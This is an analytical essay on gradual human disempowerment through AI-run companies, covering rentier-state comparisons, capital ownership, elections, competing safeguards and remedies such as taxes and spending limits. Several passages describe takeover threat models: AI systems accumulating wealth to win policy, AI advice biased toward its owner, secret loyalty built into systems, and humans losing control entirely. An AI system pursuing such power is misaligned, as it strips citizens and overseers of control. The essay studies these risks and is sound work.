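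For its power to grow without limit, an AI system would need to win policies that made later ones easier to win. Examples include laws that let AI-run companies donate directly to candidates or hide their political spending. Such laws are dangerous, but their number is limited, and they are among the laws that journalists and rival politicians watch most closely.

The economic side of the loop may have no such ceiling. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that there is "no natural limit" to how concentrated the information economy could become. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and people who produce it earn little. A company that gathers and controls information on a huge scale can still profit from it, and when two such companies merge, they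 become stronger than they were separately. In the extreme case, which the researchers call a "capital singularity", one actor or a handful would own almost all wealth and information.

This argument is theoretical, and the world does not yet fit it. 80,000 Hours notes that no company earns even 1% of the world's GDP. But if the argument is right, an AI company could become politically dangerous without economic and political power reinforcing each other. A company that spent a constant 1% of its revenue on politics would double its political budget whenever its revenue doubled, even if the spending brought back nothing.

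### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need people less. A ruler with oil money doesn't have to negotiate over taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison, but they name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly well off by world standards, although they can't vote out their rulers. The mistake matters because comfort without power may be the more likely result of an AI economy. A government with plenty of AI revenue could afford to keep people content, and they might not notice their loss of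 power until they wanted something the government didn't.

Scholars dispute whether oil makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross (2001) argued that it does, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) argued that it doesn't. Simply comparing countries can't settle the question, because a state that was already badly governed may have few other industries, so oil would make up most of its income whether or not oil had caused the bad government. Comparing each country with its own past is fairer, but other things change over the same decades.

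Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large income from a resource. But Norway still taxes its workers heavily, and its companies and public services still need them, so it has never been in the position that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The comparison with oil states understates the risk to citizens in that oil states still need people to run hospitals, carry rifles and clean streets, even if many of them come from abroad, while advanced AI might replace those people too. But AI companies, unlike oil wells, can move their profits to another country to avoid tax. Irwin and colleagues describe how multinational companies already do this by transferring software and other intangible assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. A government that lived on AI revenue might therefore have to please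 the companies that paid it, even if it no longer depended on its citizens.

### Whether owning capital would protect people

The AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that people would stay in control if machines did the work and people lived on the income from owning them. His essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), as summarised by Kulveit and colleagues, uses the example of the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats had most of the advantages when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs because owning the old sources of wealth did not give them control of the new ones.

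Someone with a pension could grow richer while her share of all wealth shrinks. Suppose an AI economy grows by 20% a year while her savings grow by 5%. After 20 years her savings are about 2.7 times as large, but her share has fallen by 93%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

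Owning shares in the growing companies would give her an income, as it could have done for the aristocrats if they had sold land early enough. But a small shareholder has no control over the companies, and her claim to the income is only as good as the courts that enforce it. Those courts belong to the state, whose reasons for serving her were already in doubt. Millidge's example supports only the claim that wealth at the start of a technological change doesn't guarantee power at the end of it. It isn't evidence that a wide spread of shares would fail, since the English aristocracy never tried that.

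### What might stop the process

Arbel and colleagues answer the worry about disempowerment mainly by pointing out that humans keep the vote. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, tax A-corps and share out the money, or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of good behaviour. They could also require developers to train models in different ways, so that AI systems did not all end up with the same goals. Arbel and colleagues add that without A-corps, the profits of automation might well go to a few AI developers.

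80,000 Hours thinks that elections could lose much of their influence if the economy changed very quickly between them, while lobbying and misinformation distorted the votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and explanations of existing law. For now, voters are a strong check on issues they care about, as the 2026 midterms suggested, but a much weaker one on technical clauses.

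The vote depends partly on other safeguards, so it can't be relied on to survive their loss. A government that loses an election normally leaves office, partly out of principle and partly because officials, soldiers and taxpayers would not cooperate if it stayed. If AI replaced most of those people, principle would be the government's only reason to leave.

A government can also take an actor's wealth, as Russia did with the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky. Arbel and colleagues see this as an advantage of A-corps, because a government could confiscate the assets of one that misbehaved and then close it. But the government would have to find the money and be able to take it. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, but nobody can make a network like Bitcoin hand over coins without the private key. A government that relied on AI companies for most of its revenue might also hesitate to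 attack one for fear of frightening the rest. The power to seize fortunes protects the government, which helps ordinary people only if they control the government. Automated actors trying to avoid confiscation would also have one more reason to spend money on politics.

Competition between AI-run companies is another possible safeguard. Their lobbying might cancel out, though human lobbies cancelled out only about 20% of each other's effect in Kang's study. Arbel and colleagues argue that A-corps that profit from trade would act together against any one of them that threatened the legal order. This would help against a single rogue company, but AI-run companies would also have some interests in common. Even while competing for contracts, they would want lower taxes on A-corps and fewer inspections. If they could organise to stop a rogue company, they could also organise a campaign against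 a tax.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the most general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only feedback that makes things worse. People in them lose their jobs and influence and do almost nothing about it. Past technological changes provoked strikes, riots and new political parties, and English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Resistance to AI already includes hunger strikes, attempts to poison training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike, which won rules on the use of AI. The professionals whose jobs are now at risk may also find it easier to organise than the textile workers did.

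Jedlička adds that a forecast can change what it predicts. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. A forecast of disempowerment could instead defeat itself, because people who believed it would act to prevent it. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development, which could happen well before the technology reaches the level that people fear. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of job losses, and China's government controls companies more tightly than America's does, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

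This is a good criticism of any scenario in which people stay passive, but it is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider attempts to use the state or culture as a brake and argue that these can backfire. Jedlička's examples also show that resistance often fails. He admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a government that suppresses unrest may come out stronger. He also expects many people to support AI because their incomes will depend on it, so a backlash might set two groups of citizens against each other.

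He also concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that people could still lose control permanently. The timing of the unrest would matter a great deal, because strikes lose their force once the economy no longer needs workers. The present backlash is encouraging mainly because it has come while governments still need the people who are angry.

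### Three outcomes that differ in severity

People use "AI takeover of politics" for several outcomes that would require very different responses.

| Outcome | Who decides | How bad it would be | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capture of regulators | Human officials who favour an industry | Unsafe products, unfair taxes, weak rules | An election, a lawsuit, press exposure or a new law |
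| Rule by a few human owners | Whoever controls the most capable AI systems | Almost everyone else loses any say, and nothing restrains abuse | Quarrels among the rulers, foreign pressure or their deaths |
| Loss of human control | AI systems, or institutions that run without people | Anything from comfortable irrelevance to extinction | Perhaps nothing |

A regulator is captured when it serves the industry it is supposed to supervise. Human-run companies have captured regulators, and governments can recover from it, as they did with tobacco. An AI-run company could capture a regulator the same way, through jobs, briefings and donations.

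Even if humans stayed in charge of AI, most of humanity could still lose control, because a dozen people might own every AI-run company and command every system. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen. Great wealth makes political influence easier to gain, which in turn makes it easier to gather more wealth. A military might train its AI systems to obey a particular leader rather than the law, or a developer might build secret loyalty into systems that governments later bought. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but one that needed no human soldiers would be easier to organise.

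80,000 Hours describes a fictional scenario in which AI companies pay most US federal taxes by 2032. The president proposes to block a merger between two of them. Economic models that run on one company's AI predict disaster if he does, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The country still has elections, and the episode looks like ordinary capture. But every source of advice on the decision depends on the company that benefits, so nobody is in a good position to discover the problem. A captured regulator usually still has independent critics, so their absence is a useful sign that capture is becoming something worse.

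In the last outcome, even the owners lose control. They might approve decisions they no longer understood, because a company that waited for its owners to understand would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour that was too fast, large and complex to follow. They compare the milder version of this outcome with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little influence over the states around them although their cultures are in some ways livelier than ever.

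Rule by a few owners is a separate risk from people losing control to AI, and a measure against one can make the other more likely. Giving a handful of trusted people tight control over AI reduces the chance that AI escapes human control, but increases the chance that those people end up ruling everyone else. Spreading powerful AI widely has roughly the opposite effects.

### Which link each remedy would cut

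**Limits on what AI systems may own** would act at the start of the loop by keeping money away from automated actors. Kulveit and colleagues propose restricting AI ownership of assets, among other measures, and the size licences that Arbel and colleagues mention would have a similar effect. A company could evade a simple cap by splitting into many companies, so a cap would need a reliable register of owners. It would also have to apply in much of the world, because an AI-run company could register wherever there was no cap. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps. The more profit a limit prevents, the more people gain by getting around it, and countries that impose one may fall behind those that don't.

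Another way to leave AI companies with less money is to make them pay more for the information they use. Vincent and colleagues want journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information to bargain with AI developers as a group, much as unions bargain over wages. They prefer this to regulation alone because AI companies have so much influence over regulators. Collective bargaining would also give people an income and an organisation that did not depend on the state. But the producers could bargain only for as long as AI developers needed new work from people.

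**Wider ownership** would affect *b*, the share of gains that goes back into politics. Paying dividends leaves a company less to spend on lobbying. If millions of people held the shares, the income would not have to pass through the government, which would avoid some of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But shareholders also profit when the company wins favorable policies, so millions of people living on AI dividends might support weaker AI rules, as residents of a mining town may support the mine. Wider ownership would also do little to limit lobbying if managers, human or AI, decided what to spend. Shareholders would need a vote on political spending, or a rule against it in the company's constitution.

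**Taxes on AI** would reduce what the actor keeps. If the government took a share *t* of policy gains, each dollar would lead to 2.5 × (1 − *t*) × *b* dollars in the next round. Stopping the growth would take a tax above 20% for an actor that reinvested half of its gains, and above 60% for one that reinvested everything. In practice governments can't tell policy gains from other profits, so they would have to tax both. A well-funded actor might also make lowering the tax its first lobbying goal.

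Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and developers charge for. With a 10% tax, a developer would owe 10 cents for every $1 it billed. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the number of tokens and report the tax. Each country would collect the tax on tokens used there, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too.

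A tax on AI use might help governments pay for services as wages shrink, but it would hardly affect political influence. The tax would fall only on final consumers, so a company that used AI in its business would generally not pay it. A company that ran a model on its own computers would be hard to tax, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem. Even if the tax applied, computing is a small part of the cost of persuasion. A 10% tax would have added only half a cent to the roughly $3.68 that Chen and colleagues paid for each conversation they recruited through Meta.

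A token tax would also only partly avoid the rentier-state problem. Consumers would end up paying much of it, so the government would still have a reason to care whether people could afford to buy things. But if people were spending money the government had given them, it would mostly be taxing its own payments. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt such taxes early, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens, and that advice seems sound for most of these remedies.

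**Limits on political spending** would be the most direct way to break the loop, because they act on the link between money and policy. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) recommends restricting corporate political speech as one of several "firewalls" between the economy and the state, along with budgets for long-term planning that politicians can't take money from in a crisis. In the United States, *Citizens United* blocks a general restriction, and a narrower one on companies without human members would still let AI-run companies with human owners spend on politics. Lobbying would continue in any case, because governments need to hear from companies to regulate them well.

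Sahoo also simulated weaker measures, such as procedures that let people challenge automated decisions. With them, human institutions lost the ability to recover after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. This is weak evidence about the real world. The model assumes a self-reinforcing decline, so it can show how one might proceed but not whether one will happen, and nobody has yet observed a government going through one.
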